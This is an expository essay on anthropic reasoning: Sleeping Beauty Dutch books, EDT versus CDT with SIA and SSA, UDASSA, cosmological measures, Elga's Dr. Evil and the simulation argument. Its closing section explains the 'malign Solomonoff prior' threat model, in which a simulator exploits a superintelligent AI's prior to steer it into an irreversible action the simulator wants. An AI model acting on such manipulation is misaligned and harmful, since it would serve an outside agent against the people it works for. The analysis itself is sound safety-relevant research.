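*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post, defends double counting, both for EDT with SIA and for EDT with SSA over all observer-moments. A defender can say that one of the two nines is evidence about which world is actual, while the other is a fact about what follows if the agent presses. The post also argues that losses foreseeable in advance are irrelevant to an agent who never occupies that earlier perspective. An agent who came into existence in front of the button never had 0.01 as her own prior, so it is not obvious why she should act on it.

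This is a fair reply to the accusation of inconsistency, but a hundred groups of such agents would give up 49 utilons in total, and each agent could work this out. In the discussion of the post, its author accepts that an agent who can rewrite herself should commit to the policy that is best according to her beliefs at that moment, though not according to her beliefs from before she updated.

An EDT agent who accepts SSA counts the copies only once, through the effects of her choice, but that is enough to make the smallest reference class less harmful than it first seems. Suppose two theories of a vast universe are equally probable, and a million copies have her evidence under the first theory while one deluded copy has it under the second. Her beliefs stay at 1/2 each, but if she cares about every copy, she acts as if the evidence had nearly settled the question in favor of the first theory.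 For example, a device that helps each user under the first theory and harms each user by the same amount under the second is worth building, because a million copies would gain if the first theory is true and only one would lose if the second is.

### Sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004, and Briggs another against thirders who follow EDT. In both, Beauty bets once on Sunday and again each time she wakes, and she knows the arrangement from the start.

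| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock's waking bet | +10 | −10, twice |
| **Total** | **−5** | **−5** |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs's waking bet | −20 | +5, twice |
| **Total** | **−5** | **−5** |

A halfer who follows CDT values Hitchcock's waking bet at $\tfrac12(10) - \tfrac12(10) = 0$, so a tiny bonus is enough to make her accept. A halfer who follows EDT expects to lose 20 on tails, so she values the bet at −5 and refuses. A thirder who follows EDT values Briggs's waking bet at $\tfrac13(-20) + \tfrac23(10) = 0$, so a tiny bonus is also enough to make her accept. A thirder who follows CDT counts only one gain of 5 on tails, so she refuses.

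Briggs proved in 2010 that the two remaining pairs, CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing, are immune to Dutch books. The proof assumes that Beauty expects to bet the same way at every awakening she can't distinguish, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin. As Conitzer points out, the proof also implicitly assumes that she has the same information whenever she wakes.

Without that last assumption, EDT is vulnerable to a guaranteed loss under either counting rule. In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". If she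 accepts every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" now has a probability of 2/3, since she wakes twice in any case. The ticket has an expected payout of 22, so a CDT agent refuses to pay 24. An EDT agent reasons that the black room poses exactly the same choice, so she would do the same there. If the coin landed "opposite", she buys two tickets and gains 18. The expected value is

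$$\tfrac23(18) - \tfrac13(24) = +4$$

and she accepts. Her mistake is that she includes the benefits of accepting in black rooms but omits some of the costs. The bet loses money in a black room when the other room is grey, and the white walls have already ruled that case out.

This example weakens a recent defence of halfing. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) responds to Hitchcock's Dutch book by rejecting CDT as unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. Rejecting CDT protects a halfer from Hitchcock's bets, but if she adopts EDT, she is still vulnerable to Conitzer's unless she denies that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other.

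### Matching the best advance policy

An agent can avoid sure losses by never betting, so immunity to them is a weak requirement. A stronger one is that her choices maximize her expected total, calculated with the prior. Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT always meets this stronger requirement in *additive* games, where Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she later knows, and each act adds its own amount to the total regardless of the others. The nine-copies problem is additive because each press in world 2 subtracts 50/9 from the total. Conitzer also shows that a halfer who follows CDT fails the requirement in some additive games.

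The condition matters, as another of Conitzer's examples shows. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. There is no coin, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. If a CDT agent is sure that her other two presses are the same as each other, pressing Right now gains her $100 whether those two are Left or Right. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have got $200 by always pressing Left.

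*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates a more general result by Oesterheld and Conitzer, parts of which go back to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The result covers games that are not additive and allows the agent to randomize. A policy is *stable* for a pair of rules if those rules never give an agent who follows it a reason to depart from it. Every policy that is best in advance is stable for EDT with double halving (SSA with the smallest reference class), and every policy stable for that pair is also stable for CDT with thirding.

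The second implication does not work in reverse, as a change to the nine-copies problem shows. Suppose the first press in world 2 causes the whole loss of 50 and later presses add nothing. A policy of pressing is still worth +0.49. A CDT agent with SIA who expects the other copies to press will press too, since her own press does no further harm. But if she expects them to refrain, her press would cause the whole loss, so pressing is worth −3.25 and she refrains. Both policies are stable, and CDT gives the copies no way to move together from refraining to the better policy of pressing. EDT with SSA recommends pressing, because the agent compares all the copies pressing with none of them pressing.

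Suppose instead that the loss occurs only if all nine press. The best policy is to press with the probability $p$ that maximizes $0.99p - 0.5p^9$, which is $p \approx 0.83$, for a value of about +0.73. A CDT agent with SIA has no reason to deviate from this policy. The probability that the other eight copies all press is $p^8 = 0.22$, so her own press has an expected value of $\tfrac{11}{12} - \tfrac{1}{12}(50)(0.22) = 0$.

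In this theorem, an EDT agent treats her choice as evidence only about copies with exactly her information, and holds her choices in other situations fixed. This excludes the reasoning about white and black rooms that led to Conitzer's Dutch book. When there are several situations, a policy can be stable for EDT with double halving without being the best in advance, because no change in a single situation would improve it but changing two together would. The first implication therefore does not work in reverse either.

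Cooper and colleagues extend the result for CDT to agents whose choices depend on each other without being copies. In one example, Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability $p$, her twin Theodora will cooperate with probability $\tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43p^3$. The same dependence would arise if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Theodora chooses twice, which would take six simulations, so Dorothea assigns credence 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. With that belief, the best advance policy is stable under CDT. The method works whenever the dependence is differentiable. If the dependence jumps, in some cases no reasonable self-locating belief can make CDT agree with the best policy.

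Some games become additive if the agent measures success differently. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) considers a Beauty who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible, and therefore maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. Her bets before and during the experiment are then consistent, and she is immune to Dutch books. Suppose that at each awakening she stakes a fraction $f$ of her wealth on tails at even odds. Heads multiplies her wealth by $1-f$ and tails by $(1+f)^2$, so the value of the policy in advance is

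$$\tfrac12\log(1-f) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2\log(1+f)$$

A thirder who considers one awakening at a time maximizes $\tfrac13\log(1-f) + \tfrac23\log(1+f)$, which is two-thirds of the same quantity, so she stakes a third of her wealth either way. Logarithms turn the product of her two winnings into a sum, so each bet contributes separately, as in Conitzer's theorem.

### Whether good bets show good beliefs

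A probability that leads to good choices may still be a poor guide to which world is actual. So even if CDT agents choose well by thirding and EDT agents by halfing, that may not make those credences correct. Conitzer illustrates this by modifying the game with three awakenings. A biased coin leads to the original game with probability 0.99, and otherwise to a game that pays $100 for each press of Left. A CDT agent with the correct credence still presses Right every time. If she reversed the probabilities and gave the original game only 0.01, she would press Left and earn more on average, even though her credence would be wrong. An agent could instead choose a policy without settling the probabilities, as in the anthropic decision theory of Armstrong (2011).

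Conitzer's additive games remove this problem, and he thinks his theorem gives some support to thirding. A halfer can still reply that Beauty, once awake, should maximize her expected payoff given her current beliefs, even if this conflicts with the plan she would have made on Sunday. To test belief alone, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the chocolate she is about to eat, so her choices at other awakenings don't matter to her. Her bets should then reveal her credence, but he doubts that we can learn much more from such a restricted case than from the original puzzle.

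## Weighting a location by how hard it is to describe

SSA and SIA normally divide a world's probability equally among the agent's copies in it, which is impossible if there are infinitely many copies. An alternative is to extend the Solomonoff prior to locations, so that a hypothesis is more probable when both the world's laws and the agent's location in that world have short descriptions.

### A theory that contains every universe

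Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, considers a theory that nobody would accept. Write out the whole numbers in binary and join them into one endless string:

$$1,\,10,\,11,\,100,\,101,\,110,\ldots \;\rightarrow\; 11011100101110\ldots$$

Every finite series of bits occurs somewhere in this string. If our universe is finite, a detailed digital film of its whole history is such a series, so the string contains it. A program of a few lines can print the string, which makes the program a perfect description of the universe and one of the shortest possible.

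The string also contains every film that matches ours until today and differs tomorrow, so we can't use it to predict anything until we specify our position in it. But our film, read as a binary number, is its own position in the list, so specifying that position takes about as many bits as writing out the film.

Hutter concludes that a complete theory has two parts. A program $q$ generates the universe, and a program $s$ extracts one observer's observations from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he selects the one with the smallest total

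$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

The number string has a tiny $q$ but an enormous $s$, so it ranks lower. The same sum applies to Sun-centred and Earth-centred models in astronomy. The Sun-centred model has to convert its predictions into positions as seen from Earth, and that conversion is part of $s$. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if its simpler $q$ saved more bits than the conversion added.

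Under this rule, specifying a location takes few bits compared with specifying the physics, even in a large universe. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Picking Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, compared with his rough guess of 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that, for a program that simulates known physics. Making the universe a billion times larger adds only about 30 bits to the location's description.

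Hutter also gives an argument for preferring short programs. Suppose your universe comes from a program chosen at random from all those of at most $L$ bits. If the shortest program that fits your observations has $l$ bits, adding unread bits to the end gives about $2^{L-l}$ programs with the same output. A program one bit shorter has twice as many of these extensions, so you are most likely to be in the simplest universe that fits. Hutter calls the premise *universal self-sampling*. Unlike SSA, it needs no reference class, because it samples programs and locations instead of observers. It assumes that every computable universe is a candidate and that a random program is the right starting point.

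### Adding up the programs

Hutter's rule picks one best pair, whereas UDASSA, which Wei Dai developed on an internet mailing list in the late 1990s, adds up the weights of all the programs. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains the name as "Universal Distribution" plus "absolute self selection assumption". The universal distribution is a Solomonoff-type prior over all patterns of information, and a pattern's weight under it is its *measure*. Under the absolute self selection assumption, you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with the chance of each proportional to its measure.

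Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their measure from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that picks out the observer. A program that listed the observer's experiences directly would be much longer. The weight of a world $w$ and a location $i$ in it then has roughly the same form as the prior over Cai's hypotheses, with the address in place of the bridge:

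$$P(w, i) \propto 2^{-(L(w) + L(i \mid w))}$$

where $L(i \mid w)$ is the length of the address.

Suppose one hypothesis has 500 bits of laws and places you at a 100-bit address, while another has 490 bits of laws and a 120-bit address. If we count only the laws, the second is favored by $2^{10}$, or 1024, to 1. Adding the addresses brings the totals to 600 and 610 bits, so the first is favored by the same ratio.

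Each copy adds weight because it has its own address. If the rival world contained 1,024 copies of you, each with a 120-bit address, their combined weight would equal that of the single copy in the first world, and the odds would be even.

Weighting locations by address length works even in an infinite world, because distant locations have long addresses and so get little probability. Suppose there is an endless row of numbered rooms with a copy in each. One standard way to write room numbers, so that a program can tell where each number ends, uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. The rooms then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32 and so on. These sum to 1, which equal probabilities for infinitely many rooms could not do.

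The split into laws and address is an assumption. The shortest program might mix the two, for example by reading the bits that encode the laws and then reading the same bits again as coordinates. The location at those coordinates would then have a much shorter description than its neighbours, for no reason that anyone living there could discover.

### What an extra copy is worth

Whether UDASSA roughly agrees with SIA depends on which kind of address is shortest. People often expect them to agree because copies add weight. Suppose a world has $V$ possible positions, $R$ observers and $n$ copies of the agent, and a program picks out each copy by its number in a list of all the positions, all the observers or only the copies.

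| The address picks from | Bits per copy | Combined weight of the copies | Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | $\log_2 V$ | $n/V$ | 1/3 |
| All observers | $\log_2 R$ | $n/R$ | 1/2 |
| The copies alone | $\log_2 n$ | 1 | 1/2 |

The second row is SSA, and the third is SSA with the smallest reference class. The first row matches SIA if the worlds are the same size, but otherwise it favours worlds where copies are dense rather than numerous. If a theory implies a trillion times as many copies because its universe is a trillion times larger, each address is about 40 bits longer and the theory gains nothing. If the extra copies fit into the same space, the theory gains a factor of a trillion. So UDASSA avoids the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion only when the extra copies come from a larger universe.

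Nobody knows which kind of address is shortest. An address that counts positions needs no definition of an observer, but after finding a position the program still has to compute somebody's experiences from the matter there. An address that uses the concept of an observer has to include bits that define it. The shortest address may work in some way that no one has thought of, and no program can compute which it is. This seems the most damaging objection to UDASSA as a practical guide, because people can easily choose the kind of address that gives the answer they already wanted and then attribute that answer to the universal distribution.

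### The computer two atoms thick

The best-known argument for UDASSA concerns a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person. Someone carefully separates its two layers, each of which could run the simulation alone. If the thick computer contained one observer and the separated layers contained two, the separation would double the person's weight. It would be hard to say when this happened, because the layers might work independently while touching or constantly synchronize while far apart. UDASSA avoids this question because each layer has its own address before and after the separation, so the person's total weight never changes.

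The drawback is that a thick computer counts double from the start. Wei Dai objected by imagining a choice for the simulated person. She can move to a computer one atom thick, or she can toss a coin and have the simulation shut down if it lands tails. Each option halves her expected measure, so UDASSA seems to make her indifferent between a change she would never notice and an even chance of destruction.

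One reply is that the address could be a short program that finds a computer and follows it through time, rather than a bare position. Removing a layer would then hardly change the length of the address, and the person would lose almost nothing by moving to the thin machine. If the layers separated, the address would need one more bit to say which half to follow, so each half would get half the weight and the total would stay the same. This result is better, but it holds only if tracking programs are shorter than positions, and the argument for counting the thick computer double depends on the opposite. Someone who can accept that there is no exact moment when one computer becomes two has little need for either version.

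### Privileged addresses

Measure also depends on surroundings outside the observer's mind. Suppose a direct address takes 100 bits, but a conspicuous object nearby takes 30 bits to describe, and the route from it to the observer takes 50. The observer's total falls to 80 bits, which gives her about a million times the measure of an identical copy with no landmark. If someone scattered copies of you across the galaxy, you should apparently expect to wake up near something easy to describe. Defenders accept this in principle, but reply that most landmarks take more bits to describe than they seem to, since a program has to define "supermassive black hole" before it can use one.

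In One Button Per Agent, such a bias can make the agents lose utility. Suppose the agents are exact copies, and agent 2's address is 6 bits longer. Each agent has a credence of 1/65 that she is agent 2. That is below the CDT threshold of 1/51, so each values pressing at about +0.2 and presses. Together they lose 49 utilons. Agent 2 is misled because her credence depends on the length of a description she could not have known.

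A defender could say that an agent who does not know which address is shorter should treat the two alike. This is sensible, but it restores the equal shares that UDASSA was meant to replace, and it does not work for infinitely many rooms. Wei Dai raised the possibility that measure represents how much one *cares* about each observer-moment. Pressing would then not rest on a mistaken belief, but the agents would have to value some people less because of where they are, which Oesterheld's agents do not.

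These biases depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Finney points out that the distributions defined by any two machines differ by at most a constant factor, which is why the distribution is called universal. When a scientist compares theories that predict different data, enough data will outweigh the constant. But copies have the same evidence, and if their futures are also alike, no observation will favour one address over another. In the example with totals of 600 and 610 bits, a machine that shortened the second hypothesis by 11 bits relative to the first would reverse their ranking.

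Even without these problems, UDASSA would not tell an agent what to expect. In Wei Dai's example, a person is copied at time 0 and the copy is copied again at time 1, so there are three people at time 2. The person at time 0 might expect to be the original with probability 1/3, because the three observer-moments have similar measure, or 1/2, because there were two people after the first copying and only the copy was copied again. UDASSA gives each observer-moment a weight but does not connect any moment to a later one. Its strict adherents would say that there is no fact about which of the three the person will become, and that she should choose using the weights alone. Wei Dai later rejected UDASSA, and his work on updateless decision theory does not use expectations about which person one will become.

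### Testing an assumption about which copy we are

Physicists met the same problem in cosmology, where many models imply a universe so large that everything humanity has recorded occurs in it more than once. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, separate two kinds of prediction. A theory $T$ makes *third-person* predictions about what happens at each copy of our data. A *first-person* prediction about what we will see next also requires the probability $\xi_i$ that we are copy $i$. These probabilities form the *xerographic distribution*, which even a complete, deterministic theory of physics does not supply.

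Their proposal is to test the two together. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, apply Bayes' rule to pairs, with a separate prior for each part:

$$P(T, \xi \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T, \xi)\,P(T)\,P(\xi)$$

They illustrate it with a universe that goes through $N$ cycles, each of them red or blue. Every cycle has the same small probability of containing observers, whatever its colour. One theory says that all the cycles are red, the other that only some are, and we see red. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, the second theory says that 100 of them are red, and each cycle has a 1/10 chance of containing observers. The probability that somebody sees red is then above 0.9999 on both theories, so that fact is useless as evidence. If we assume that we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe, our probability of seeing red is 1 on the first theory and about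 1/10 on the second, so the observation favours the first by about 10 to 1. If we assume only that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who see red, the observation favours neither theory.

The method matters most for *Boltzmann brains*, chance arrangements of matter that briefly have the same memories as an ordinary person. Suppose a theory implies one ordinary observer with our data and 999 Boltzmann brains, whose next experiences will be chaotic. If we are equally likely to be any of them, the chance that the next few seconds will be normal is 1/1000. When they turn out normal, some cosmologists conclude that the theory is false. Srednicki and Hartle answer that the mistake may be in giving each observer the same probability. If we assign all the probability to the ordinary observer, the same theory predicts a normal future. They add that someone who believed she was a Boltzmann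 brain would have no reason to trust the evidence that led her to the theory.

This is a good account of what an experiment can refute, but it depends heavily on the prior over distributions. For any theory that allows our observations to occur somewhere, one can choose a $\xi$ that gives all the probability to the copy that will see exactly what we later see. The theory and this $\xi$ together would pass every test. To exclude such pairs, one has to penalize contrived distributions, and a natural penalty is the number of bits needed to state them. Waiting a few seconds also has a problem, since a larger set of Boltzmann brains could have false memories of having waited.

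The philosophical literature offers some support for treating equal shares as optional. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that indifference between copies is not an a priori principle of rationality. But Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, find that unequal weights, although they help against scepticism about Boltzmann brains, lead to puzzles about deferring to known chances. UDASSA shows how one can arise. In a universe where every sequence of coin tosses happens to somebody, a run of ten heads is easier to describe than an irregular sequence, so the observers who see it have slightly more measure. An agent would then expect heads a little too often from a coin she knows to be fair. (Defenders reply that after a long irregular history, a program needs extra bits to switch to a regular pattern, so the effect should be small.)

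### Simple rules for sharing out a world

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, keep equal shares and bring in simplicity only where equal shares do not make sense. They hold that in a finite world, your prior probability of having some property should equal the proportion of all observer-time that has it. Suppose 1 in 20 of those who perform an experiment get a certain result on one theory, and 1 in 1,000 on another. Getting that result favours the first theory by 50 to 1, even if the universe is so large on both theories that somebody was bound to get it.

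In an infinite world the proportion is infinity divided by infinity. One can count within a sphere, let the sphere grow, and see whether the proportion settles down. Dorr and Arntzenius describe an endless road with a wall across it. The houses are 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Growing spheres give a probability of 100/101 that you live in the west. But if one adds houses to the count in equal numbers on both sides, the answer is 1/2. Neither method is so much simpler than the other that a reasonable person must use it alone, so they recommend a weighted average:

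$$P(\text{I am } F \mid H) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(F)$$

Each *measure* $\mu_i$ is a simple rule for dividing probability among the locations in the world that $H$ describes, and simpler rules generally get larger weights $w_i$. With equal weights, the probability of living in the west would be about 0.75.

The same problem is serious in cosmology. In models of *eternal inflation*, rapidly expanding space keeps producing pockets of ordinary space, which together contain infinitely many observers. One simple way to count them is to include everything that forms within a fixed time from some starting surface, then let that time increase. New pockets form so quickly that the youngest always dominate the count, and almost all the observers in it are freak fluctuations in space that is still lethally hot. Some physicists take such results as a reason to reject eternal inflation.

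Dorr and Arntzenius disagree. Suppose this measure has a weight of 1/2 and gives our evidence a probability of $10^{-30}$, while a second measure has the same weight and gives it $10^{-3}$. The average is about $5 \times 10^{-4}$, so including the first measure only halves the probability that the theory gives our evidence. After updating, the second measure has practically all the weight. Our evidence counts strongly against a cosmological theory only if *every* reasonably simple measure makes that evidence very improbable.

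Dorr and Arntzenius's formula is closer to UDASSA than it looks. Suppose an address consists of a short rule of $k$ bits, followed by random bits that the rule uses to pick a location. The rule then contributes $2^{-k}\mu(i)$ to the weight of location $i$, and adding up the contributions of all such rules gives a weighted average of the same form. But UDASSA also allows a rule such as "always choose room 1", which gives one person more weight than everyone exactly like her. Dorr and Arntzenius instead apply simplicity to rules for dividing a whole world's weight among its observers, and in finite worlds they require the shares to be equal. This removes the bias that made both agents press in One Button Per Agent. They admit that simplicity cannot be the only requirement, because some very simple rules would count rocks as observers.

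Dorr and Arntzenius treat such a rule, or measure, as part of a reasonable prior, so evidence can shift weight from one measure to another without showing that any of them is true. They reject the common way of talking about measures found in the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who has written that there is "some correct measure that nature subscribes to", as if experiments could discover it. They find such facts obscure and see no good reason to believe in them. Their position is more modest than Tegmark's, and it still gives cosmologists everything they need to make predictions.

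### Doing without the outer world

Hutter, Finney and the cosmologists all start with a world. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, develops his alternative, in which the self is fundamental and the outer world is only an approximation. What exists at each moment is a *self state*, an abstract pattern that contains everything there is to say about an agent at that moment. A law gives the likelihood of each possible next self state, and it depends only on the present one. In his simplest model a self state is a string of bits $x$, and the next state adds one more bit $b$ with a probability given by Solomonoff's predictor, $M(b \mid x)$. (To avoid choosing one universal machine, Müller counts only those results that hold for all of them as predictions of the theory.)

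This supplies the link between one moment and the next that UDASSA lacks. It also changes what a copy is. If a thousand Boltzmann brains and one ordinary brain share your present pattern, you are the pattern they all realize, rather than one of the brains without knowing which. The regularities in that pattern determine what you should expect next, so you should expect an ordinary future however many Boltzmann brains there are.

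The theory gets this result by making successful induction a law of nature, whereas most philosophers would want an explanation of why induction succeeds. The simplest model also leaves no room for forgetting, because each state contains all the earlier ones, so it can't describe the Sleeping Beauty problem. Müller is trying to repair this defect.

It also doesn't settle what to do in One Button Per Agent. If the two agents are exact copies, neither has a credence that she is agent 2, because both are the same self state. A CDT agent needs that credence to work out what her press would cause. Müller's probabilities concern what she will experience next, but the 50 utilons are lost in a world she shares with someone else.

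## Worlds in which the agent is simulated

Most of the copies discussed so far exist for reasons unconnected with the agent's choice. The predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the participant to forecast her choice, but someone might also create a copy to change what the original does. The simulator can do this without any power over the original, as long as the original thinks that the copy probably exists and cannot tell which of the two she is.

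### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) gives the standard example. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable base on the Moon and plans to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The message says that the Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message too. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should have a credence of 1/2 that he is Dup, and should surrender.

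Elga calls two centered worlds *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers cannot tell their situations apart. His *principle of indifference* is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. The principle applies only within a single possible world, so a person can accept it without thinking that she is as likely to be a brain in a vat in some other possible world as to be who she seems to be.

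Elga derives a special case from a story about a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him. They also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads and no effect on anything else. Al and the duplicate then wake up in indistinguishable states, knowing the set-up. Elga needs three premises about Al's credences:

1. His credence in heads is 10 percent, because he knew the coin's chance beforehand and has learned nothing about how it landed.
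2. If he supposes that he is Al, his credence in heads is still 10 percent, because the duplication happens either way.
3. If he supposes that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads is again 10 percent.

By premise 2, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". By premise 3, "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". The two tails cases are therefore equally probable, and premise 1 makes them 45 percent each. The heads cases get 5 percent each, so Al's credence that he is Al is 1/2.

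Elga defends premise 3, the controversial one, with a variant in which the coin toss determines who wakes up. If it lands heads, the researchers put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they put Al into one. Whoever wakes up knows that the supposition in premise 3 is true. Elga argues that he should still assign heads a probability of 10 percent, since he knew all along that somebody would wake up in exactly this state. His memories of being Al are not evidence for heads, because he would have them in either case.

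In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar and Guth (2021) accept equal credence as a reasonable assumption but call this derivation circular. An example makes the charge plausible. If Al starts out 90 percent confident that he is the original, "heads and I am Al" has a probability of 9 percent, and so does "tails and I am the duplicate". These are the only two ways he could wake in the coma case, so waking would raise his credence in heads from 10 to 50 percent. Waking leaves his credence in heads unchanged only if he already considers the two identities equally likely.

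*Against Self-Location* objects to using the coma case at all. Only one person wakes up in that case, so being unsure who he is amounts to being unsure how the coin landed, which is a fact about the world. When both people wake up, either could know how the coin landed and still not know who he is, so a credence that suits the coma case need not suit this one. The paper grants that Elga may have described how people naturally assign credences, but says this is not enough to support scientific conclusions.

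Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks Elga confuses ignorance with a known risk. In one of his examples, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane assigns probability 1/6 to the die having landed on 2. She then learns that Mack's horse has won, so the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won the race. Because Jane knows nothing about horses, her precise 1/6 becomes vague. When Al wakes up in the coma case, he similarly learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson would represent Al's state by a set of probabilities, like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism. The set might run from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1. Either set is symmetric between the two candidates without giving each a probability of 1/2.

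Equal credence also leads to strange results when the number of duplicates has no limit. Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil captures Odysseus and rolls a die. On a 6 he tortures his prisoner. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates, and rolls again for both, doubling the group each time until a 6 comes up. Each prisoner has a 1/6 chance of torture on his group's roll. But the last group always contains more than half of all the prisoners, so equal credence puts each prisoner's probability of torture above 1/2, however many groups there are.

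These objections weaken the case for a credence of exactly 1/2, but Dr. Evil's decision does not depend on that figure. In One Button Per Agent, a CDT agent whose credence that she is agent 2 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 values pressing the button at between −19.4 and −29.6, so she refuses. Her choice is open only if the range extends below 1/51, and even then she refuses if she assumes the worst. Dr. Evil has good reason to surrender if he cannot dismiss the possibility that he is Dup and cares enough about avoiding torture.

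Elga dislikes one consequence of his reasoning, that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing 200 brains in vats, in the same state as his own, and ordering that any that surrendered be tortured. He would then be 99 percent confident that he was one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) likewise calls it "somewhat unsettling" that the principle favours situations with many duplicates. The paper nevertheless defends Elga's reasoning about Sleeping Beauty, which gives the same answer, 1/3, as the paper's own separate derivation.

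### The simulation argument

Dr. Evil learns about his duplicate from a reliable message. Elga also discusses a story of Hartry Field's in which the evidence comes from the agent's own observation. A maintenance man dusting some brains in vats notices that they are all receiving input from a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are many such brains, indifference implies that he is probably one of them.

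Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003 applies similar reasoning to everyone. Let $f$ be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to acquire enormous computing power, and let $N$ be the average number of simulations of its ancestors' history that such a civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the real history did, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

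$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{fN}{fN + 1}$$

If one civilization in a thousand reaches that stage and each runs a million simulations, $fN$ is 1,000 and the fraction is 1000/1001. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true, though he does not claim to know which: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none of those that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost all people like us are in a simulation.

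Getting from the fraction to a credence requires a broader principle than Elga's, because the simulated people's experiences are only of the same general kind as ours, not exactly the same. So the choice of reference class matters again.

We estimate $f$ and $N$ from the physics and computers we have observed here. A common objection is that if we live in a simulation, these observations may be no evidence about the simulators' world, so anyone who accepts the conclusion loses the reasons for accepting the premises. A defender can reply that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence is good and supports the premises, and if we are in one, the objection does not change that fact. This reply makes it hard to accept the premises while remaining confident that we are not simulated, but it does not justify the figure of 1000/1001. A simulated person can trust that figure only if the simulators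 copied their own physics, which they would do in a faithful simulation of their ancestors but perhaps not in one built for another purpose.

### How a simulator could exploit a simplicity prior

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe a simulator that wants something from the agent it simulates, which Bostrom's simulators need not. Kappa is a superintelligent Cartesian AI in our universe, and Mu is a superintelligent agent in a purely hypothetical universe. Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. Kappa cannot rule out that it is in one of them, and its prior may make it overwhelmingly confident that it is. Mu can then make the simulation differ from our world at a chosen moment, in a way that leads the real Kappa to take an irreversible action that Mu wants.

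Paul Christiano published an earlier version of the argument in a 2016 blog post. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains its central idea with an invented version of Python that ignores letters and digits outside quoted text unless each appears ten times in a row. A program with 100 such characters would need 1,000. But the command *exec* runs quoted text as a program, so one can write its four letters ten times each, put the ordinary program in quotation marks, and need only about 140. The shortest way to do almost anything in this language is to write it in ordinary Python and run it with *exec*. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts Kappa's input might simulate another universe, whose inhabitants have their own aims.

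Mu's simulation can take fewer bits to describe because its bridge can be shorter. A program that predicts Kappa's camera from our physics has to find the camera among everything in the universe and translate fields into pixels. Mu can write the pixels directly onto some conspicuous part of its own universe, such as one cell of a cellular automaton at regular intervals, and a program needs few bits to read them there. Mu itself finds Kappa by reasoning about who is likely to exist. This takes a lot of computation, but the Solomonoff prior does not penalize running time.

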